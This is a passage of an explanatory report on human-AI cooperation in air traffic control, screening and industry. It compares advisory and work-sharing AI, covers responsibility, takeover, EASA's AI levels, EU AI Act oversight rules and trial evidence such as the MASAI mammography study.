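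Any written record also goes out of date. Lindley and colleagues' framework, not yet tested, describes a cycle in which partners build a shared understanding, act on it, gradually lose it as circumstances change, and have to rebuild it. In an air traffic sector, for example, "turn A behind B" might still be on the display after B has climbed to another level. The turn would pass STAR's final check because it causes no new conflict, although A no longer needs to turn. Someone has to notice that the reason for the turn has gone, which is easier if the display shows the reason.

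## Who is responsible for what the AI does, and can the operator take over?

The operator usually remains responsible for what the AI does, even when the AI chose the action and carried it out. Taking over when something goes wrong is hard, because the operator needs to have been following the AI's work, and horizontal cooperation is meant to free the operator from following it.

### Authority without responsibility

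Jean-Michel Hoc, whose definition of cooperation the Valenciennes engineers adopted, argued that designers can give a machine the authority to decide and act on a task, but not responsibility for it. Responsibility means having to answer for the result. Investigators can read a program's records after an accident, but no one can suspend its licence or make it pay compensation.

Under horizontal cooperation, the operator has to answer for actions the AI took. This was one of the certified controllers' complaints about SPECTRA V1's implicit mode.

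A common reply is that designers and employers share the responsibility. Suppose SAINTEX turns an airliner into the path of a third aircraft. The designers decided that the program could handle this kind of conflict because it was simple enough. The employer decided how much traffic one controller would handle and whether the controller could reverse an assignment. The controller on duty may have done nothing to cause the error.

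This reply is consistent with Hoc's claim, since it assigns responsibility to other people and not to the machine. But it undermines the further claim that the operator alone is responsible. It seems fair to blame operators for a machine's action only to the extent that they could have noticed the mistake and prevented the harm. If so, how much responsibility an operator can fairly bear depends partly on the system's design. A controller who can see the planned turn and cancel it has a real chance to prevent an accident, but loses that chance if the assignment is irreversible.

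### Watching only one's own tasks

Complacency means not adequately checking work that has been handed to a machine. With an advisory AI, it leads operators to accept wrong advice, but they must still look at the advice before acting on it. When the AI acts by itself, they do not have to look at all. Operators can then end up watching only the tasks they kept, with nobody watching the rest.

In SPECTRA V2, which had two human controllers, those who did not allocate tasks felt less responsible for them. This may have been reasonable, because a human colleague had taken over the decision. A single operator has no such colleague, so the result may not apply to one person working with one AI. The controllers also kept checking what SAINTEX did, so the division was incomplete.

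The Maastricht experiment, with one controller and one program, is closer to that case. Its controllers knew they were responsible for the delegated flights but still watched them less closely, so telling operators that they are responsible does not guarantee that they will watch.

Checking the AI less can be reasonable. If it takes ten seconds to check a delegated conflict and the AI mishandles one in 10,000, an operator would spend about 28 hours checking for each failure found. That might be worthwhile if the failure could cause a collision, but it leaves less time for the operator's own conflicts, where mistakes may be more common. Telling complacency from sensible priorities requires knowing roughly how often the AI fails and how much harm its failures do, and operators of a new system know neither.

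### The takeover problem

The more the machine does, the less the operator may know about the situation if it fails. Suppose SAINTEX turns an aircraft off its course and stops working before turning it back. A controller who had ordered the turn would remember that a second order was due. A controller who had delegated the conflict would have to notice that the aircraft was off course, work out why, and then decide what to do. Operators who seldom do the task themselves may also lose the skill they need to take over.

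The problem grows with the number of tasks the AI handles. If a controller needs 40 seconds to understand and resolve each conflict, and warnings come two minutes ahead, the controller can resolve at most three conflicts that become urgent together. If the AI is handling ten, the controller can't serve as a backup for all of them. Designers could limit the AI to three such conflicts at a time, but then it would take less work off the controller. Otherwise they need a fallback that doesn't depend on the controller. On a production line, this can often be a safe stop, which isn't possible for an airliner in flight.

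A more reliable AI may make up for a less attentive operator. Suppose one program advises and another acts by itself, and each deals with 10,000 conflicts:

| Program | Mistakes by the AI | Share the operator catches | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises, wrong 1% of the time | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Acts, wrong 0.5% of the time | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| Acts, wrong 0.25% of the time | 25 | 60% | 10 |

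The acting program that is wrong 0.5% of the time makes half as many mistakes as the advisory one, but twice as many get through because the operator misses 40% of them instead of 10%. To be as safe as the advisory program, the acting program has to make only a quarter as many mistakes. If it makes even fewer, it is safer, even though the operator notices less.

### Do failures get worse as automation increases?

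Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues to their critics, summarises the meta-analysis on which the effect is based. That analysis, led by Linda Onnasch and published in 2014, pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The degree rises when a machine does more of a given stage of the work or takes on a later stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

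The analysis used rank correlations, which would be 1 if an outcome rose with every increase in automation and −1 if it always fell.

| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance when people have to resume the task by hand | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

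All four results are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the costs. The researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to confirm an effect in the expected direction. With two-sided tests at the 5% level, only the improvement in routine performance would be statistically significant.

The drawbacks seemed most likely to appear when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. In vertical cooperation, the program may only guide the operator through the problem, but if it proposes a solution, it is already helping to choose an action. Keeping the AI away from the controls may therefore not be enough to keep the operator well informed.

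The main challenge came from Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who doubted that results from simple laboratory tasks apply to complex work. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree. They then analysed an experiment in which professional crews ran a simulated nuclear power plant. The experiment compared manual testing of the plant's pressure relief system with testing assisted by a program at three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation did not respond significantly worse, and their measured awareness was better.

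Wickens and colleagues object that the valve failed but the program didn't, so nobody had to take over from it. The awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, which they can know without knowing the current values. The study also didn't measure routine performance, and it may have had too few crews to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt further removed from the work as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues concede that their 18 experiments lacked real operators in complex workplaces, and they call the question open. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their doubts.

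The objection about the valve is the most serious. The nuclear experiment provides some evidence that an operator with a working assistant can still deal with a fault in the plant, but little evidence about an operator whose assistant has just failed. Researchers have since argued about what should count as an automation failure in such experiments. The definition matters because these two situations make different demands on the operator.

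Research on driving suggests that the effects of automation depend greatly on what people do with the attention it frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, found that drivers' awareness deteriorated compared with manual driving when they turned to other activities. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe the findings on partial automation as mixed, with some studies finding an unsuitable level of mental workload and others a level similar to manual driving. A driver can choose to keep watching the road, but under horizontal cooperation the operator is supposed to turn to other tasks, which is the condition in which drivers' awareness deteriorated.

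Slides published by NASA propose that more transparent automation can reduce the damage by helping people stay aware of the situation. This is plausible for takeover, since a display of SAINTEX's unfinished plan would show the controller which order was still due. Transparency is less promising for catching mistakes, because in the experiment with uncrewed vehicles described earlier, seeing the aid's calculations hardly improved people's ability to reject its wrong advice.

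### Approving each action or letting the AI run

Data are now available from everyday use of AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks. In a typical programming tool, the user can approve each action before the agent takes it, which keeps the cooperation vertical, or let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong, which makes it horizontal.

Anthropic (2026), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, examined how people supervise its programming agent, Claude Code. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops and waits for the user.)

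Experienced users therefore seem to change how they supervise rather than stop supervising. But their higher rate of interruption doesn't prove that they are more attentive, because someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one when asked and so has less need to interrupt. The figures also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. Interrupting works well for software partly because programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but a controller who interrupts a bad turn still has to deal with where the aircraft is now.

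The agent can also bring the operator back in by asking a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. A question asked before the AI gets into difficulty gives the operator more time to respond than an alarm afterwards. But the AI will not ask when it is confidently wrong, because it has to recognise its own uncertainty first.

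### The European aviation levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI mainly by how much authority remains with the end user, its term for the person using the AI. In air traffic control, that would be the operator. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on AI, from March 2024, defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other partner's approval.

| Level | EASA's name for it | What the AI does | End user's authority |
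|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full |
| 1B | Human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | "Directed decision and automatic action implementation" | Full |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | "Supervised automatic decision and action implementation" | Partial |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | "Safeguarded automatic decision and action implementation" | Limited, upon alerting |
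| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | "Non-supervised automatic decision and action implementation" | Not applicable |

"Directed" means that the end user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. "Supervised" means that the AI makes some decisions fairly independently, while the end user can still intervene in every action and the two share awareness of the situation. At Level 3A, the end user overrides the AI only when an alert shows that safety or security requires it. EASA's example is a person who monitors a fleet of drones and ends the flight of any drone in trouble. The person does not have to fly the drone, which avoids the takeover problem.

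EASA also distinguishes 2A from 2B by how the human and the AI work together. At 2A, the AI helps end users reach their own goals, and the designers fix the division of tasks in advance. At 2B, the AI and the end user share a goal and can redivide the tasks as the situation changes.

These definitions are still guidance. In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which would introduce detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the notice covers Levels 1 and 2, and that a further notice would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds guidance for Level 3 and for symbolic AI, which includes expert systems like SAINTEX. Comments closed on 12 August. A paper EASA (2026) presented to aviation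 authorities in September also lists a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with an end user or contributing to a decision.

### Where the levels and the two structures differ

EASA's Levels 1 and 2 broadly match vertical and horizontal cooperation respectively, but the boundary differs slightly. In Millot's scheme, a program that carries out a manoeuvre only when the controller presses a key is still vertical. EASA could place the same program at Level 2A, which includes AI that automatically carries out a course of action the end user has chosen.

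EASA also gives each system a single, permanent level based on its most independent function, whereas horizontal cooperation can change from one task to the next. Maastricht's planned ARGOS system, for example, would handle simple flights itself and advise on complex ones. EASA would set the whole system's level by its handling of simple flights, even while it was only advising.

SPECTRA V1's implicit mode fits none of the levels well. Level 2 requires that the end user can intervene in every action, but the controller could not give orders to an aircraft that SAINTEX was handling. Even Level 3A allows an override after an alert. The implicit mode had the best safety figures in that experiment, but this mismatch would make it hard to classify and even harder to approve.

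The word "cooperation" also causes confusion, because EASA and the Valenciennes engineers use it differently. EASA's definition requires neither shared awareness nor communication. The engineers thought cooperation needed both, so they built AMANDA's common work space. Their meaning is closer to what EASA calls "collaboration".

EASA agrees with Hoc about responsibility at Levels 1 and 2. The end user remains accountable, even at 2B, where the user has only partial authority. EASA reasons that the user keeps full oversight and can override the AI at any time. But an override is little help to a user who has not noticed the problem. EASA's own 2B example shows how easily this could happen. The AI manages an aircraft's speed while the pilot manages its attitude (the angle at which it flies) and does not touch the throttles. Raising the nose tends to slow the aircraft, so each has to follow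 what the other is doing.

EASA's September paper warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal operations. Issue 02 also ruled out machine learning, initially, in the parts of a system with the highest safety requirements, so EASA was not relying on human takeover alone. The September paper leaves open who remains responsible for a decision when automation is advanced.

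Pilots' associations would close the gap by keeping authority with people. In a joint position paper, the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (ECA & IFALPA, 2025) argue that humans should retain full control and accountability in all operations. Taken literally, this position would rule out 2B, where the human has partial authority. An overloaded operator would also lose some of the relief that comes from handing over a whole task.

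### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act spreads the duties more widely. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Another article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This partly supports the reply that designers and employers share responsibility.

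Article 14 does not require either structure. An AI may act on the process, provided the operator can oversee it and intervene. Irreversible assignments like those in SPECTRA V1 would be hard to reconcile with that condition.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the obligations that now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as critical infrastructure. These systems could include an AI that serves as a safety component in a power plant. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the start date for AI built into regulated products.

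The requirements apply to aviation through the sector's own rules, so neither date determines when an air traffic control centre must comply. EASA wrote its 2025 notice in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the amending law also changes the EU's basic aviation regulation.

Article 14 is hardest to satisfy at Level 3, where the human is far away or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the proposed Issue 03, describes two approaches. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent program monitors the system instead. Delegated oversight is hard to reconcile with Article 14, which calls for oversight by people, so someone would presumably have to supervise the monitoring program. That person would have even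 less reason than SAINTEX's controllers to follow the process from minute to minute, and would probably hear of a problem only after both programs had failed to deal with it.

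## When should an AI advise, and when should it share the work?

An AI should advise when the operator has time to judge its answers. It should share the work when advice would still leave the operator overloaded, provided it can finish whole tasks safely by itself. The evidence comes partly from experiments that changed the machine's role while keeping the work the same, and partly from a large medical trial in which one AI both advised and shared the work.

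### Changing the machine's role

Endsley and Kaber gave 30 people a simulated control task and varied how much of it a computer did. Their paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), divides the task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. The automation also failed several times, so the researchers could see how well people recovered.

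| What the computer did | Effect |
|---|---|
| Carried out the chosen option | The largest improvement in performance, but poorer recovery when the automation failed |
| Generated options together with the person | Worse performance than when either generated them alone |
| Selected the option | Lower workload and better awareness of the situation, but only slightly better performance |

The result for carrying out options supports letting the AI act on the process, as long as the designers have planned for its failure. The result for generating options is a reason to be careful with advice, because a program that lists solutions while the operator is also thinking of some comes close to the arrangement that did worst. A designer can avoid this by having only one partner generate options. The AI might list the options and the operator choose, or the operator might set the strategy and the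 AI calculate the details.

The finding of better awareness is harder to reconcile with later research. In the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, awareness tended to fall as automation increased. That analysis deserves more weight than one experiment with 30 people, but its evidence on awareness was also weak.

Pacaux-Lemoine, who analysed the SPECTRA experiments in her thesis, later studied factories in which products and machines organise themselves. Each production robot attracts unfinished products with a digital signal, whose strength depends on the robot's queue and condition. This method copes well with small disturbances but does not guarantee that the factory will meet its target, so the operator can change the strength of the signals. An assistance program only advises the operator, by simulating a change before the operator makes it. According to *Human-machine cooperation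 to design Intelligent Manufacturing Systems*, first results with such a program showed better overall performance and acceptability.

*From Human-Human to Human-Machine Cooperation in Manufacturing 4.0* (Habib, Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues, 2021) describes ten-minute tests in which students ran a factory of this kind. Twenty students each ran production and two delivery robots alone. Another 24 worked in groups of three, in which one person ran production, one ran the delivery robots and one assessed how the others were doing. The groups made more products and used less energy, but these differences were not statistically significant. People in groups also felt more in control of the shuttles that carried the products, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.049).

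This experiment varied the number of people but not the machines' role, so it can't show whether an AI should advise or act. The students who scored well and often used the assistance program also reported more workload and frustration, which hints that advice can add to an operator's burden. These students may simply have been trying harder, but running and interpreting a simulation takes time that a busy operator may not have.

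### One AI with two jobs in breast screening

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one with an AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the AI procedure worked:

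1. The program gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations receive each score.
2. It sends examinations with a score of 10 to two radiologists and all others to one.
3. The radiologist sees the score, reads the images and then turns on marks that highlight suspicious areas. The program provides marks only for scores of 8 and above.
4. The radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. For the riskiest 1%, the instructions were to recall her unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

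The program's choice of how many readers to use is implicit allocation, because nobody has to approve it. The program also advises by marking suspicious areas, but it cannot recall or clear a woman by itself.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years.

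| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 44% reduction in readings comes from the allocation. We get 61,257 readings, almost exactly the reported total, by counting one for each woman, a second for the 3,800 high-risk examinations and the 368 that the program failed to score, and two for each of the 2,023 consensus meetings. The marks could have changed this total only slightly, by affecting how often radiologists called a meeting.

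The 29% increase in cancers found at screening is harder to attribute to either allocation or advice. Allocation alone seems an unlikely cause, since it removed the second reader from about 92% of examinations. Advice is a more plausible cause, but the risk score is used for both. It determines how many radiologists read a scan, and they also see it as an estimate of how likely cancer is. Hernström and colleagues intended this information to make radiologists more alert with high-risk scans and less inclined to raise false alarms with low-risk ones. They suggest only tentatively that this effect explains their result, because the trial tested the whole procedure at once.

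Two other trials come closer to testing the jobs separately. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that in the Korean study AI-STREAM, a single radiologist read each scan, with the AI only giving support. Radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with this support and 5.01 without it, an increase of 13.8%. ScreenTrustCAD compared different readers on the same scans. One radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9% more). The AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 7% fewer to 4% more).

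In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI acted as a separate reader instead of advising the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists did not see the AI's results, and that a scan above a set risk score went to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had flagged it. AI-STREAM therefore supports the idea that advice contributed to the extra cancers detected in MASAI, while ScreenTrustCAD suggests that an AI can replace a second reader without reducing cancer detection. The review advises against combining the three trials' results into one figure because the trials addressed different questions.

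ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* both report 12% fewer interval cancers with AI. The trial does not establish such a reduction, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. It does show that the rate was not more than 20% higher, which was its main aim. A procedure that nearly halves the number of readings without a serious loss of safety is already useful, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce it.

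If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers, but there were only 11 fewer. Unless this gap is due to chance, it suggests that most of the extra cancers would have appeared after two years or might never have caused symptoms.

The trial gives a good reason to leave the recall decision with radiologists. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the riskiest 1%. If the program had recalled all 655 of these women by itself, about 400 women would have returned for tests in addition to the 1,110 whom the radiologists recalled.

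### Air traffic agents take a controller's exam

Air traffic control has no comparable trial. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no system in use automates the controller's decisions. They therefore asked whether an AI could meet the standard for a beginner. They adapted the five-month basic course that NATS, a British air traffic control provider, gives its trainees, and had instructors assess two agents on three unseen 30-minute exercises.

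Hawk follows rules that its designers drew from interviews with experts. Falcon searches for the most efficient set of paths that meets its constraints. An agent needs a satisfactory grade in every area to pass.

| Agent and date of test | Areas it passed | Areas it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination with other sectors | Safety, control of aircraft, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
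| Hawk, August 2025 | Control of aircraft, planning, coordination with other sectors | Safety |

Both agents kept the aircraft apart, so the safety grades do not mean that any came too close. But controllers must also *ensure* separation, which means that each order has to leave the aircraft safe even if no further order follows. Hawk's assessor noted six failures to do this and one unsafe order.

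This standard is especially important for an AI that shares the work. If SAINTEX had stopped after turning an aircraft but before turning it back, the controller would have had to work out SAINTEX's plan and finish it. An agent that ensures separation leaves the aircraft safe if it stops at that point, so the controller has time to find out what happened.

A newer agent, Mallard, aims to meet this standard. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* explains that Mallard simulates the next hour under varying winds and pilot response times before it issues an order. It also checks what would happen if aircraft received no instructions for 15 minutes. To keep the calculation manageable, it requires airspace with fixed GPS-guided lanes. Controllers have reviewed its reasoning, and it has resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, but it has not yet taken the assessment.

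The agents controlled the traffic alone, and the assessment left out radio communication and human factors. Even a pass would therefore not show whether an agent can work with a human operator. In Millot's terms, the assessment tests an agent's know-how but not its know-how-to-cooperate.

### Criteria for choosing

The choice depends first on the **time available**. Advice is useless if the operator cannot read it, judge it and act on it before the deadline. If that takes 40 seconds and the process will pass a dangerous limit in 20, the AI can help only by acting itself.

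The same calculation applies to workload across many tasks. Suppose a controller faces 20 conflicts in an hour and can safely spend 48 minutes on them. Without help, each conflict takes four minutes, so all 20 take 80 minutes. If advice reduces this to three minutes each, the total is still 60 minutes, which is 12 more than the controller can safely spend.

Now suppose the AI takes over *k* of the conflicts, and the controller needs half a minute to keep track of each. If the controller resolves the others without advice, the total time in minutes is

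4 × (20 − *k*) + 0.5 × *k*

which fits into 48 minutes only if the AI takes at least ten. If the controller has advice for the others, the 4 becomes a 3, and it is enough for the AI to take five. Advice therefore remains useful when the AI shares the work, because it halves the number of conflicts that the AI has to handle alone.

**Separability** determines how much time each handover saves. Half a minute per handover is realistic only if the AI's aircraft stay clear of the controller's. If the aircraft interact and the controller needs three minutes to follow what the AI is doing, handing over a conflict saves no more time than advice would.

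The AI's **accuracy** must be measured on the tasks it would take over, since its average may hide weaknesses there. It should be compared with the accuracy of an operator who is as busy as the real one will be, because an operator who is better than the AI when rested may be worse when overloaded.

Reversibility depends on the time available as well as the action. An operator who checks each delegated task every two minutes and needs 40 seconds to correct a mistake may take up to 160 seconds to notice and correct it. A wrong temperature setting in a large tank might allow hours. A wrong turn that will bring two aircraft together in two minutes does not allow enough time, even though the controller is free to turn them back.

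**Keeping skills** matters over months and years. Operators who may have to take over need practice, including at the routine tasks that are easiest to hand to the AI. Advice provides this practice only if operators work on the problem themselves rather than just approve an answer. Under horizontal cooperation, they can keep some routine tasks that the AI could do, but this loses part of the time the AI would save.

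### A slow diagnosis and an overloaded control position

A power plant operator who has six hours to find out why a pump has begun to vibrate is in a very different position from the controller with 20 conflicts an hour.

| Criterion | Vibrating pump | Overloaded controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Six hours | A few minutes per conflict |
| Workload | One problem | 60 minutes of work even with advice, and 48 minutes to do it |
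| Separability | One diagnosis, hard to divide | Some conflicts are far from other traffic |
| Accuracy | AI 90%, operator 80%, but the operator knows about a recent repair that is missing from the data | Unknown until the AI has passed a suitable test |
| Reversibility | Stopping the pump halts production for a day | Good only if each order leaves the aircraft safe |
| Skills | The fault is rare, so the operator needs the practice | The controller still resolves most conflicts |

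The AI should advise the operator about the pump, because the operator has time before the deadline to take another measurement, ask for the AI's reasons and call a colleague. This would be true even if the AI were right 99% of the time, because the operator could easily check the one fact the AI lacks, the recent repair. The machine should still be able to stop the pump by itself if the vibration suddenly becomes dangerous, because there may be only seconds to decide.

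The overloaded controller needs an AI that takes at least five conflicts and advises on the rest, but that need doesn't show that a particular AI can do the job. An agent with Hawk's grades from August 2025 should not receive those conflicts, because those grades did not meet the safety standard for beginners.

Until an AI agent resolves some of the conflicts itself, the control centre has to limit the traffic. In 48 minutes, the controller can resolve 12 of the 20 conflicts without help or 16 with advice, so even with advice the centre would have to keep four out of the sector.

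### Mixing the structures and switching between them

The AI can have more authority over one part of the work than another. *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink et al., 2019) divides work into three layers, using the example of people moving a table. At the operational layer, two people carry the table. At the tactical layer, a third tells them when to turn. At the strategic layer, they decide where it should go. A fourth layer spans the other three and covers communication about the cooperation itself, such as who should lead. A person and a machine can cooperate differently at each layer.

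In MASAI, the program acts by itself at the strategic level, setting how many radiologists read a scan, but only advises on the scan itself. The assisted mode of SPECTRA V2, which had two human controllers, was closer to the reverse. A program only proposed how to allocate conflicts, but SAINTEX resolved the ones allocated to it by itself. MASAI's arrangement leaves more room to correct a single mistake. If the program scores a scan too low, one radiologist still looks at it and may find the cancer. If SAINTEX chose a bad turn, the aircraft would already be turning by the time a controller could notice.

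The arrangement can also change over time. In the controller's case, the simplest plan would be no help up to 12 conflicts an hour, advice up to 16, and shared work above that. The change to shared work should come before the controller is overloaded, because the controller needs time to learn what the AI has taken on. The drawback of this plan is that controllers would share work only in the heaviest traffic, so they would need to practise it in quieter periods.

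Research on cars shows why such changes are difficult. Flemisch and colleagues distinguish traded control, in which the person and the machine take turns, from shared control, in which both act at the same time. When a driver takes back control, most of the delay comes from working out what is happening on the road, rather than from moving the hands and feet. The delay is shorter if the driver and the automation both act on the steering wheel throughout, because the driver can feel what the automation is doing. The H-Mode design has three settings, in which the driver does about 80%, 20% or none of the control. An air traffic controller has no steering wheel, so the display would have to show continuously what the automation is doing.

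Switching one machine at a time is a more modest option. In the factory that Habib and colleagues studied, the operator could steer a delivery robot with a joystick or click on a map and let it find its own way, while the rest of the factory carried on as before. *Human-Robots Team Cooperation in Crisis Management Mission* (Habib, Pacaux-Lemoine and Millot, 2018) applies levels of automation to work with firefighters, in which the operator sits in a command post and the robots enter the dangerous area. It describes four levels of cooperation for a team of one person, an assistant program and two robots. This proof of concept shows that designers can build such levels but does not establish when a team should move between them.

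### Are two categories enough?

Shared steering doesn't fit neatly into Millot's scheme. The cooperation is horizontal because the automation can act on the process, but no allocator has assigned the task to either partner, because both steer at once. Flemisch and colleagues doubt that cooperation can be sharply defined. They prefer a list of typical attributes, such as compatible goals, predictable intentions and a way to settle disagreements, and compare this to Wittgenstein's view that no single definition covers everything people call a game.

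The terms are also ambiguous. Flemisch and colleagues mention a usage in which "vertical" means cooperation between one person and one machine, and "horizontal" means cooperation between several such pairs. It helps to check which meaning is intended when either term appears in another paper.

*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 54 experiments from 53 papers and classifies them by four characteristics: how the members depend on one another, whether their roles are interchangeable, who leads, and how information flows. Hughes and Habli found five main types of team, from an AI assistant to groups whose members have more equal standing. Eight experiments each had a combination of characteristics found in no other experiment. They therefore question whether findings from one type apply to another. Studying an AI teammate in a football video game, for example,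 may reveal little about an AI in a control room.

The AI advised someone in 32 of the 54 experiments and managed someone in only two, so this research is also mainly about advice. In 17 experiments the AI carried out actions such as controlling an aircraft or moving a character around a map. (One AI could do several of these things.)

These classifications describe differences that Millot's two categories miss, and designers will need them to plan communication or leadership. But the four characteristics don't include whether the AI can act on the process without the operator. When the operator is too busy to respond, the AI could therefore keep acting on the process in one team, while no one acts on it in another team of the same type.

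Suppose the program in MASAI could clear scans with scores of 1 to 7 by itself. These are roughly 70% of all scans, so the number of readings would fall from about 61,000 to about 24,000. The program, the scores and the radiologists would be the same, but no person would see a cancer that the program had scored too low. According to ecancer, Gommers stressed that the tested procedure still requires at least one radiologist to read each scan. The result for AI alone in ScreenTrustCAD suggests that the change might work, but MASAI's safety results would not cover it, so it would need its own trial.

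The distinction is most useful when designers apply it to each function separately. MASAI's program acts when it allocates readers and advises when it marks a scan, so a single label for the whole system would hide that difference. The power to act also doesn't explain every result. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, people did worse when they and the computer generated options together, even though neither had acted yet.
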